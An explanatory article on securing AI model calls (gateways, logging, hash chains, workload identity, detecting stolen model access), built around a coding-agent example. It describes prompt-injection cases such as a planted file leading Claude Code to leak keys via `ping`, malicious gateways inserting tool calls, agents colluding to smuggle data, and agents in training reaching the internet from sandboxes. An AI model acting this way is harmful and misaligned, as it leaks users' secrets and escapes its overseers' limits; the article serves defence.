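# Security controls for model invocation: attestation, sandboxed execution and least privilege for AI systems

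## What a model call is and which security ideas apply to it

Security controls for model invocation govern how a program uses an AI model: who may call the model, which model and software produce the answer, where the data goes, and what other programs may do with the reply. A *model call*, also called an invocation or inference request, is one request to an AI model and its response. When an outside company hosts the model, the request crosses the internet to that company's machines. It carries a credential that identifies the account to charge, so even a trivial question uses the account holder's authority.

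A model call returns only text. According to Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The calling program sends the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model's response can then contain a structured block that names a tool and fills in the arguments. This block is a *tool call*, a request for other software to carry out an action such as running a command or querying a database. The program reads the block, performs the operation, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back in a new model call. The loop usually ends when a response contains no tool call.

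The *harness* is the ordinary software around a model that builds its input and executes its tool calls. An *agent* is a program that calls a model repeatedly and executes the tool calls the model outputs. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes that usage of "agent" varies.

Some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers rather than in the customer's software. One request may trigger several searches before the customer's program receives any result, so a check in the customer's harness would run too late to stop them.

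The requests are also bigger than a user might guess. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles one. Codex puts general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the agent's file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user's configuration, and the working directory before the user's message. It then resends the whole conversation, including tool output, with every model call until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a file the agent opens early may leave the machine again with each later model call.

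### Alice's failing test

Take a developer, Alice, who asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent does four things:

1. It calls a hosted model, sending Alice's request, the error message and some of the source code.
2. It runs code: the test itself, and whatever commands the model's tool calls contain.
3. It fetches packages, because the test needs a library from a public registry.
4. It opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changed code into the shared version, in Alice's name.

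In practice, the agent returns to step 1 between the other steps, because each test result or download becomes input for the next model call. It uses Alice's employer's account with the model host, the permissions her computer gives her programs, and her identity at the code host.

A thief may steal the credential from step 1. A key for a model provider is a *bearer token*, a credential that works for whoever holds it. In October 2026 an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode, which makes coding-agent software, and may have exposed the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys of 1.4% of users of its hosted Console. As The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains, deleting a key from Console does not cancel it. A spending cap in Console does not stop a thief, who can send requests straight to the provider. Users reported unexplained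 charges of up to $1,700, though OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied a key. The token that opens the pull request in step 4 usually also works for whoever holds it.

Steps 2 and 3 bring in text that Alice did not write, such as error messages, comments in source files and package documentation. *Prompt injection* is text that an outsider plants in a model's input and that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is indirect when the attacker does not interact with the system but leaves the text where an agent will read it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven real attacks, one of which could happen to Alice. The attacker hides instructions in a code file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads the file, opens another file that holds secret keys, and runs the network command `ping` on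 a domain name that contains the keys. Looking up the name is enough to send the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that can send data to unknown sites, but mistakenly allowed `ping` without it.

The operator of the machines that answer step 1 may be dishonest or may have been hacked. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos seeded about two million prompts with unique links and credentials, then watched for anyone using them. The traps revealed that attackers had stolen data from inside three hosting companies for months without the companies noticing, as The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports. Some of the stolen requests carried a setting that is supposed to stop the host from storing anything. In other cases, sellers on one marketplace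 offered models at the lowest prices and logged what customers sent themselves. Dragos also found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens (word fragments) to every prompt, so the model answers a different prompt from the one the customer wrote.

A model can also cause harm without an attacker, by making a mistake or pursuing the wrong goal. In step 2, its mistakes can affect anything Alice's account can reach. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, and instead collected all the variables on the machine and leaked live passwords. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a more serious case from 2026, in which OpenAI found that agents in training had reached the internet from environments without internet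 access, and that its training may have reinforced this behaviour.

The remaining threat is the insider, who already has permission. A colleague who can edit the agent's standing instructions can insert changes in step 4 that go out under Alice's name, and an employee of the model host may be able to read what arrives in step 1. The Frontier Model Forum also counts agents as possible insider threats once an organisation deploys them internally.

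### Authentication, authorization and three old principles

Most of the vocabulary for dealing with these dangers comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request. To authorize is to grant a *principal* access to something. A principal is any person, program or organisation that can hold permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder also call the principal the "unit of accountability", which is awkward for Alice's pull request. The code host correctly authenticates the token as hers and confirms that she may open pull requests, but it then logs her as the author of something a program did.

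Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles, and three of them matter most for model calls.

*Least privilege* is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. It is meant to limit the damage from accidents as much as from attacks. Alice's agent needs to change files in one repository, download from one registry and open a pull request. It does not need to merge the pull request or read her email. Listing the permissions for one task is easy, but doing so in general is hard. An ordinary phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, while an agent's purpose depends on what the user types. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker, and so needs to write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue,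 the agent needs only to read it. A person or program has to work out the new permissions from the new request, when the agent's input may already contain an outsider's text.

*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access. The system must also reliably identify where each request comes from, and its designers should be wary of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. Agent software often falls short. Codex, for example, has a sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files, system functions and network addresses a program can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

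Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found a similar gap in three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools a model can call, but by default none of them checks whether a call is allowed with the specific values the model has filled in. For example, a refund tool that accepts any well-formed account number will also accept an attacker's account number.

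How much this matters depends on how often models produce such calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests in which the planted text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%. These were attempts in a test environment, not actual break-ins. Rates varied widely among the flagship models, one of which never attempted the action while others did so often. Even a 19% average is far too high to rely on the model's judgement when the tool moves money.

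The third principle is *denial by default*, which means the system refuses whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for it because mistakes then tend to block access, which people notice quickly. If Alice's employer forgets to grant a permission the agent needs, the agent gets stuck and someone soon complains. If the employer instead keeps a list of forbidden actions and forgets one, the omission goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The `ping` case shows the risk of making the list of allowed actions too broad, since approving a command with every possible argument allows a great deal.

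Developers train models to refuse harmful actions, and this helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests still allows 1%, and an attacker can keep searching until one gets through. An ordinary program that compares an account number with a list does not have that problem. The same check can stop a tool call whether it resulted from an injected instruction, an honest error or a hidden fault from training. But checks on tool calls do not protect against a thief who uses a stolen key elsewhere or a host that copies prompts.

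### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for a party who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler wrote optional debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

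Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and the compiler would need revising whenever a new one appeared. The underlying problem is that the compiler has authority from both the user who runs it and the company that installed it, and it can't indicate which authority it is using when it opens a file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct output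 there.

Agents can go wrong in almost exactly the same way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks a company agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, so the employee gets the list. The remedy is to run the query with the employee's permissions instead of the agent's.

Prompt injection is a harder case. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) also classes it as close to the confused deputy, because an outsider's text steers the use of privileges that the outsider does not have. But *Silent Egress* (2026) identifies a difference. The question with Hardy's compiler was whose authority the program was using, whereas Alice's agent clearly works for Alice and the doubt is about what she meant. For example, if a package's installation notes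 include a line about uploading the test log to some address, it is unclear whether that is part of fixing the test.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can treat commands and data separately. A language model just predicts the next token from all the text so far, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy and doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully cured. Developers have tried training models to give trusted instructions more weight, and marking outside text so that it stands out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates both as partial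 solutions that lower the risk but do not remove it.

Having the agent ignore every instruction it finds would not work either. A project's notes may include instructions for running its tests, and an agent that ignored them would be useless to Alice. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point about tool documentation, which has to influence the agent for the agent to use the tool at all.

Capabilities still help, because an agent with a ticket for one repository cannot damage another. But an injected instruction can make the agent misuse any ticket it properly holds. David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This rule would make the agent much less useful to Alice. Once it had read a stranger's package notes in step 3,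 it could no longer open a pull request in her name in step 4. She would have to open it herself or use a separate program that had not read the notes.

### Three things people call attestation

An attestation is a statement in which one party vouches for something to another. When discussing model calls, people use the word for three kinds of proof, each of which has a clearer name.

*Workload identity* identifies the software that makes the call. A workload is a running piece of software, such as a container or a build job, and its identity is a signed statement from the platform it runs on. If Alice's agent runs as a build job, the build platform can sign a statement naming the job and the repository it serves. The model host checks the signature and can then issue a short-lived credential. This step is called token exchange, and it removes the need for a permanent key to be stored on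 the machine.

*Remote attestation* lets Alice's employer check the software on the machine that will answer before sending it any source code. Hardware in the host's server records which software the machine loaded and signs the record, which the employer can compare with the software it expects. Often the hardware also provides a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The signed record is evidence of what is running, but it does not show that the software is free of flaws. Security also depends on where the encrypted connection ends. In the largest of the thefts that Dragos found, the intruder seems to have copied requests where they first arrived, and a TEE further inside would not have helped if the requests were already readable there.

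*Customer verification* means checking the person or organisation behind an account, for instance their identity documents or payment method. The model host learns who signed up, but a thief with a copied key can use the account without passing those checks. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in September 2026 that laboratories copying its models' abilities gain access through networks of fake accounts set up with stolen credit cards, stolen logins and harvested keys.

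## Checking and recording every model call

A *gateway* is a service through which model calls must pass and which can check, refuse and record them. Organisations often install one for convenience, because it lets many programs share a few provider accounts and puts all the bills in one place. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe how a typical gateway handles a request. With some security checks added, a call from Alice's coding agent goes like this:

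1. The agent sends its request to the gateway, with a credential that the gateway's operator issued. The encrypted connection ends there, so the gateway can read the whole request.
2. The gateway identifies the caller from the credential and looks up its policy, such as which models the agent may use, how much it may spend, and whether this repository's code may go to an outside company.
3. If the policy does not allow the call, the gateway refuses it and records the refusal.
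4. If the policy allows it, the gateway picks one of the organisation's provider accounts, attaches that account's key, and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The agent never holds the provider's key.
5. The gateway inspects the response and blocks any tool call that the organisation's permission rules forbid.
6. It passes the rest to the agent and writes a record of the call.

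Step 5 is awkward because providers usually send a response in pieces, as the model produces it. The gateway can pass ordinary text along immediately, but it has to hold a tool call until all of it has arrived, since the dangerous part of a command may come last.

### Closing the other routes

A gateway checks every call only if programs have no other route to a model. If Alice keeps a personal provider key in a configuration file, her agent can bypass the gateway without anyone intending it. The organisation has to keep provider keys inside the gateway and block direct connections from its machines to model providers. For tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search, the gateway has to decide at step 2 whether to allow them.

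Logs can have similar gaps. Amazon Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several companies. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock's invocation log covers only calls made through the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint. Some of the same interfaces are also available through the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, but the log doesn't include calls made there.

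When the gateway is down, the organisation can let calls through unchecked (*fail open*) or stop them (*fail closed*). Failing closed applies denial by default to an outage, but it can leave hundreds of developers unable to work. Failing open weakens the gateway even when it is running. To reach the provider during an outage, Alice's agent would need its own provider key and network route, which it could use to bypass the gateway at any other time. An attacker could also crash the gateway to avoid its checks. Running several copies of the gateway is a safer way to keep Alice working.

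The same choice comes up when the gateway works but cannot write to its log. One compromise is to hold records in a local queue and refuse new calls once the queue is full.

### What a useful record contains

Bedrock's invocation logging is off by default. A customer has to turn it on for each region (a geographic group of data centres) and choose where AWS should store the records. The table compares a useful record of one of Alice's calls with what Bedrock provides once logging is on.

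| Field | Example | In a Bedrock log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The role the agent runs under | Yes |
| User | Alice | Only if the session name or the caller's own tags identify her |
| Model and version | The exact model requested | A model ID or inference-profile ID |
| Configuration | Instructions, tool definitions, settings | Within the request body |
| Tool calls requested | Run the test suite | Within the response body |
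| Policy decision | Allowed, under version 12 of the rules | No separate field |
| Token counts | 25 in, 150 out | Yes |
| Time and request ID | 12:00:00 UTC, a unique ID | Yes |

Bedrock fills in every field except the tags, which the caller supplies. The tags are useful for dividing up costs but are weak evidence, because a hijacked program can tag its calls with anything.

Log entries also limit request and response bodies to 100 KB each. Larger bodies go to a separate storage location if the customer has set one up. At four characters per token, 100 KB is about 25,000 tokens, which a coding agent that resends its whole conversation can easily exceed. Without the extra storage, the missing text would tend to come from the end of long sessions, where an investigator may need it most.

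A record also has to distinguish between a requested action and what happened. When a model outputs a tool call to push Alice's changes to the code host, the action is *proposed*. If a policy check blocks it, the action is *refused*. If the check allows it and the harness starts the command, the action is *accepted*. It is *completed* only when the code host has the changes. An accepted command can still fail, for example because the network is down.

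The gateway can record the proposed command and its own decision. It receives the command's output only if the agent makes another model call, and then only as the harness reports it. Evidence that the command completed has to come from the harness, the operating system or the code host, and all the records need a shared ID so that an investigator can link them.

### Keeping prompts without creating a second leak

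The full text of a call is often the only way to find out why an agent did something strange. If an instruction planted in a package's notes made Alice's agent upload a file, token counts will not reveal the instruction. But the text also contains source code, customer data and any password the agent came across. If the harness resends the conversation with each call, a password the agent reads once can end up in hundreds of records.

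One approach is to keep the basic fields for a long time, and to keep the prompts only briefly in a separate store that few people can open. AWS's guidance on Bedrock logging describes a setup that encrypts the stored records and keeps a second log of everyone who reads, uploads or deletes files in the main storage location. The second log won't stop an authorised investigator from reading Alice's prompts out of curiosity, but it will record that they opened the file.

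Another approach is to keep only a *hash* of each prompt, a short value computed from the text that changes if the text changes even slightly. An investigator who has a suspicious text can hash it and look for a match, but so can anyone else who sees the hashes. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, point out that an outsider who knows a request was one of two candidates can use a published hash to tell which. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this guessing, but an investigator who needs the original prompt still can't recover it from the hash.

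### Hash chains

An intruder or a dishonest administrator may want to change the log itself. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the value stored with record number i. In a toy example, each record is a number, h(0) = 0, and H(a, r) is the last two digits of 7a + r.

| i | Record | Number | 7 × h(i−1) + number | h(i) |
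|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call allowed | 25 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 25 |
| 2 | Upload command refused | 62 | 175 + 62 = 237 | 37 |
| 3 | Model call allowed | 48 | 259 + 48 = 307 | 07 |

Suppose someone changes record 2 from "refused" to "allowed", which turns 62 into 63. The second hash becomes 38 and the third becomes 14, so the chain no longer ends in 07. With this toy function, the forger could restore the 07 by changing record 3 to 41. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 prevent this because nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement record that gives the same hash.

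But a forger who controls the whole log can recompute every hash after the change and produce a consistent chain. The change can be detected only if someone outside the forger's reach has kept a copy of the old final value, 07. That copy is also needed to detect that records have been cut from the end, because the first two records form a valid chain by themselves. A dishonest operator could also show different chains to different people. Xie and colleagues describe *transparency logs*, which counter this with proofs that a newer version of the log extends an older one.

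A chain cannot reveal an event that the gateway never logged. If the gateway had not recorded the refused upload, the log would contain only the numbers 25 and 48 and end in 23, with no sign of a problem. Finding missing records requires an independent count. If the provider bills for 1,000 calls and the gateway has records of 990, ten calls either bypassed the gateway or were lost from its log. A chain also cannot show that a record was true when the gateway wrote it.

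### Spotting stolen model access

Criminals steal cloud credentials to run models at the owner's expense, which is called *LLMjacking*. Some resell the access through a proxy that spreads customers' requests over several compromised accounts and hides the stolen keys, according to Sysdig, a cloud security company. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in one such campaign between December 2025 and January 2026. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that LLMjacking could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day.

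CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which an intruder had a long-term key for a cloud account. The intruder looked up the account's details and tested its permissions with trial requests that performed no actions. Attempts to call a model failed, in one case because the account's owner had never filled in a required form about the intended use. The intruder then created temporary administrator credentials, named the session to look like an ordinary login, and submitted the form. Nearly 200,000 model requests followed in two minutes before the cloud service's rate limits reduced them to very few.

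Most of the requests probably came from the intruder's own customers, since they varied widely in length, model and region. Others were tiny requests to one large model in one region, apparently sent to check that the service still worked. A Bedrock customer who had turned on logging in only one region would miss the prompts sent to the others. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, lists similar warning signs, including sudden growth in volume, unfamiliar models and activity outside business hours. CrowdStrike did not publish the final bill.

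SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a June case in which the security company Darktrace noticed an account making failed attempts to list and call Bedrock models. The account was using a long-term key from an IP address in Vietnam, while its earlier activity had come mostly from Amazon's own addresses. The failed calls and permission tests came before the expensive activity, so failures are worth logging as carefully as successes.

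Security teams can automate some of this with a detection rule such as Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, which raises an alert when someone lists the available models and then calls one with a long-term key. This combination is unusual because legitimate programs mostly use short-lived credentials. The rule reads CloudTrail, AWS's separate record of account activity, so it does not depend on invocation logging. It might still have missed the May intruder, since CrowdStrike's account mentions no listing of models. It also runs every ten minutes, and the flood lasted two, so spending caps and rate limits have to limit the damage between runs.

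Intruders can also attack the logging. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* warns that a single command can delete the logging configuration or redirect the records to storage the intruder controls. Any change to that configuration should therefore trigger an alert. Someone also has to act on the alerts, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the 2026 Hugging Face breach showed.

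### Spotting a hijacked agent

Thieves often stand out because they use an account differently from its owner. An agent that follows a planted instruction is harder to spot, since it has valid credentials, runs on the usual machine and is doing a job that someone really started. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system called AEGIS to catch such agents on shared computing clusters. (Xie and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated system, described below.)

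AEGIS starts from a profile of what the agent's task requires: the folders it may open, the network addresses and tools it may use, and how much data it may send. A user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model draft it. A probe in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, starts programs and uses the network. Once a second, AEGIS signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also checks whether one agent writes to a file that another soon reads, in case two agents are working together to move data out. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off shared storage, suspend the job, or end it and revoke its credentials. AEGIS records the decisions in a hash-chained log.

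Li and colleagues call this *behavioural attestation*. The signed evidence covers what a program did, whereas remote attestation covers which software a machine loaded.

The AEGIS tests included four attacks: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle out data. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay mostly reflects the test design, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting window. With ten-second windows, it grew to five seconds. Between 50 and 519 bytes typically left the machine before detection, which is tiny for a scientific dataset but enough to hold a 40-character AWS secret key.

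Li and colleagues tested four simpler defences against the same four attacks. Network data-loss prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two attacks, and a tool that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none. The comparison favours AEGIS somewhat, since its designers chose the attacks. When they removed any one of four specialised checks from AEGIS, exactly one attack got through, so a fifth kind of attack might well have got past all four.

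AEGIS also raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions across six workflows. Even if those actions were a random sample, the result would be consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. A coding agent may perform hundreds of actions in one session, so Alice could not work with such a system if its false-alarm rate were 7%.

With reports every second, the central verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time. The probe adds more overhead. In tests that repeated a single operation, it made opening files 24% slower and reading them 28% slower. In simulations of mixed work, the total overhead ranged from 0.33% for heavy computation to 3.87% for jobs that constantly read and write files. A coding agent running a test suite is probably closer to the second figure.

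The profile is the weak point, because an injected instruction can stay within a profile that allows too much. AEGIS also relies on an uncompromised kernel, and it responds only after a violation has begun.

### Gateways as targets and as suspects

A gateway that holds provider keys for a whole organisation is an obvious target. LiteLLM is the most popular open-source gateway. According to its *Security Update* (2026), attackers published two malicious versions of its Python package on 24 March 2026, which stayed available for about 40 minutes before the package registry quarantined them. The company believes the attackers got in through a security scanner in its own build process. Customers who ran the official container image were not affected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

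In April, Clark (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-42208* an attack on the part of LiteLLM that authenticates callers, 36 hours after the flaw became public. The intruder directly targeted the database tables that hold the gateway's own keys, the stored provider credentials and the configuration, according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later confirmed attacks exploiting another LiteLLM flaw, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

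When another company runs the gateway, the customer has to trust that company as well. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free gateways, many from online marketplaces and public forums. Nine inserted malicious code into responses, and two used triggers to avoid detection. Seventeen touched AWS credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. These figures describe the cheap end of the market and don't give a rate for established companies.

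Coding agents have little defence against a gateway that alters responses. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 malicious insertions and tried them on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The crudest replaced the whole response with a malicious tool call. Others added a malicious call alongside the genuine ones, or rewrote the model's explanation to match the malicious call. Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any of these types of attack. Lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed responses helped, but neither fully solved the problem. Both check the response that arrives, and Alice's computer cannot tell whether the provider sent it.

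The gateway's records don't prove which model ran either, because the same company chooses the provider, writes the log and sends the bill. It could use a cheaper model and log the expensive one. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that only 13.3% of 120 studies on the security of model services dealt with whether customers get the service they pay for, its availability and cost, or accountability.

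Xie and colleagues move the part of the gateway that handles readable text into a TEE, out of the operator's reach. A small program on Alice's computer uses remote attestation to check the software in the TEE before sending anything. The operator can still manage accounts and billing but sees only encrypted text, along with its length and timing. The protected part is 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds per request. The design blocked all four types of attack from Liu and colleagues' study, but it isn't designed to protect against a dishonest model provider.

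Wang and Tian add a signed receipt to a similar design. Alice's employer specifies which providers the gateway may use and when it may switch. For example, the gateway might have to try provider A first and use B only if A times out. Software in the TEE enforces these terms, then signs a record of the route, the token counts, the expected charge and a hash of the complete response. If the gateway goes straight to B, or changes the response on the way back, the check on Alice's side fails.

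In controlled tests, the processing added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile when the gateway handled one request at a time. The prototype on real cloud hardware completed only 30 live requests, each with a single permitted route, so the switching rules have not been tested with a live provider. The operator can also withhold a receipt. Alice's software would detect that the call lacked confirmation, but an auditor who later saw only the operator's receipts could not tell that one was missing.

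## Proving who is calling a model

A gateway uses the credential on each request to decide what the caller may do, so the credential must be hard to steal or fake. The simplest kind is a fixed key in a file next to the program, but then the file needs protection. Encrypting the key leaves a decryption key to protect. That key could go in a secrets store, a service that hands out secrets to approved programs, but then each program needs a password for the store. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) compares this chain of secrets to the old joke that the world rests on a turtle, which stands on another turtle, and so on all the way down.

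Someone could type in the first secret whenever a program starts, but this is impractical when a cloud service starts and stops machines automatically. Developers could put the secret in the source code or the machine image, but these often end up in public repositories. Feldman and colleagues instead use information the platform already has. The cloud provider has a record of the machines it started, and the operating system's kernel tracks which processes are running. If they can confirm a program's identity, the program doesn't need a secret of its own.

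### How SPIRE issues an identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Each workload has a name such as `spiffe://example.org/ns/production/sa/openai-wif`. Here `example.org` is the *trust domain*, often a single organisation, and the path after it identifies a workload within that domain. An SVID is a signed document that contains this name.

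SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs the documents, and a small program on every machine called the SPIRE agent, which has no AI in it. If Alice's coding agent runs on a virtual machine at AWS, the process described in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* goes like this:

1. An administrator registers the coding agent with the server. The entry contains the name to issue, the machines where the coding agent may run, and the properties it must have, such as a certain user account or container image.
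2. When the SPIRE agent first starts, it gets a signed document from AWS that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server. The server confirms with AWS that the document is valid, then gives the SPIRE agent an identity of its own.
3. The server sends the SPIRE agent the entries for workloads that may run on that machine, and no others.
4. The coding agent connects to the SPIRE agent and requests an identity, without presenting a password.
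5. The SPIRE agent asks the kernel which process is calling. It then looks up facts about that process, such as its user account and container image.
6. If the process has every property in the entry, the SPIRE agent gives it a short-lived SVID.

The coding agent supplies none of the facts in step 5. Feldman and colleagues warn that a property the workload can set is worthless as evidence.

They also assume that attackers will take over some workloads, and sometimes a whole machine. Because of step 3, an intruder who controls one machine can get only the identities registered for that machine. An intruder who controls the server can create any identity in the trust domain, so the server should run on separate hardware from the workloads. The arrangement also depends on AWS to identify each machine honestly.

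SPIRE's main drawback is the administrative work of writing the entries, keeping them up to date and running the server. Feldman and colleagues call adopting it a major change to an organisation's infrastructure. A short server outage does little harm, because the SPIRE agent keeps current identities in memory.

If Alice runs the coding agent on her laptop, no cloud provider can vouch for the machine. Her employer can instead identify the laptop with a private key held in its security chip, or with a *join token* that an administrator installs by hand. A join token is still a secret that must be in place before the machine can prove its identity, but it expires after one use.

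### Reading a token

An SVID can be an X.509 certificate, the type that websites use, or a JSON Web Token (JWT). A certificate comes with a private key, and the program proves it has the key without sending it. A JWT is signed text that the program sends whole, so it is a bearer token. OpenAI accepts only the JWT form from programs that request access to its models.

A JWT has a header, a set of *claims* and a signature. The claims are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who has the token can read them. OpenAI's setup guide includes this sample, shown here without the `https` prefixes:

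| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | `spire-oidc.example.org` | The service that issued the token |
| Subject (`sub`) | `spiffe://example.org/ns/production/sa/openai-wif` | The workload that the token identifies |
| Audience (`aud`) | `api.openai.com/v1` | The service that should accept it |
| Issued at (`iat`) | 1716235422 | 20:03:42 UTC on 20 May 2024, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
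| Expiry (`exp`) | 1716235722 | 300 seconds later, at 20:08:42 |

The token's header contains the ID of the signing key. OpenAI finds the matching public key, checks the signature, and compares the issuer and audience with values that an administrator at Alice's company had entered. If the token has not expired and its subject matches one of the company's rules, OpenAI exchanges it for a short-lived access token.

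The audience claim protects against dishonest recipients. If Alice's agent sends a token to a package registry, the registry cannot reuse it at OpenAI, because the token's audience is not OpenAI. A stolen token expires within five minutes, but that is long enough for an automated attack. Anyone can write these claims, and only the signature is hard to forge, so decoding a token does not show that it is genuine. OpenAI warns against pasting live tokens into other companies' decoding tools.

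The administrator's rule can match a subject exactly or with a wildcard at the end. A rule for `spiffe://example.org/ns/production/sa/*` would admit every workload under that path, including any added later.

### Kubernetes and build-job tokens

Many organisations already have a platform that signs identities, so they may not need SPIRE. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, lets administrators create *service accounts* for programs. It places a signed token in a file inside the container and replaces the token before it expires. GitHub Actions, which runs build and test jobs for code on GitHub, signs a token when a job requests one.

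| | SPIRE | Kubernetes | GitHub Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the subject identifies | A registered workload | A service account | A repository, plus a branch or environment, for example |
| How a program gets the token | It asks the SPIRE agent, which checks the process | It reads a file | It calls GitHub from within the job |
| Who else could get it | Any process with the same registered properties | Any process that can read the file | Any step in the same job that can read the job's request credentials |

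GitHub's tokens contain the most detail about the task. According to a separate OpenAI guide, the claims include the repository, the branch, the file that defines the job, and the ID of the run. A company can require several of these to match before its job gets access. OpenAI recommends matching the path of the job's file rather than its name, because two files can share a name. It also warns that a rule that checks only the repository's owner would admit all of that owner's repositories.

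### What a valid identity leaves open

A valid token shows which workload is calling, but usually not which person the workload is acting for. If Alice and a colleague share a coding agent that runs as one service, its tokens have the same subject whichever of them made the request.

The token also doesn't show whether the agent has read a planted instruction. A hijacked agent is still the same process, running under the same user account and from the same container image, so SPIRE will keep renewing its identity. Behaviour checks such as AEGIS, described in the previous section, look for this kind of problem.

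Other code may also be able to use the agent's identity. Alice's agent installs and runs packages to fix her test. On GitHub Actions, a job with permission to request identity tokens receives the web address and credential it needs to request them as environment variables. If the agent and the test run in the same job, a malicious package could read those variables and request a token with OpenAI as the audience. GitHub would sign the token, and it would pass every check at OpenAI.

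The employer can prevent this by running the tests in a separate job without that permission. Similarly, if a SPIRE registration entry requires only a certain user account, test code running under that account also qualifies for the identity, so the tests should run under another account or in another container.

### One identity per agent, run or version

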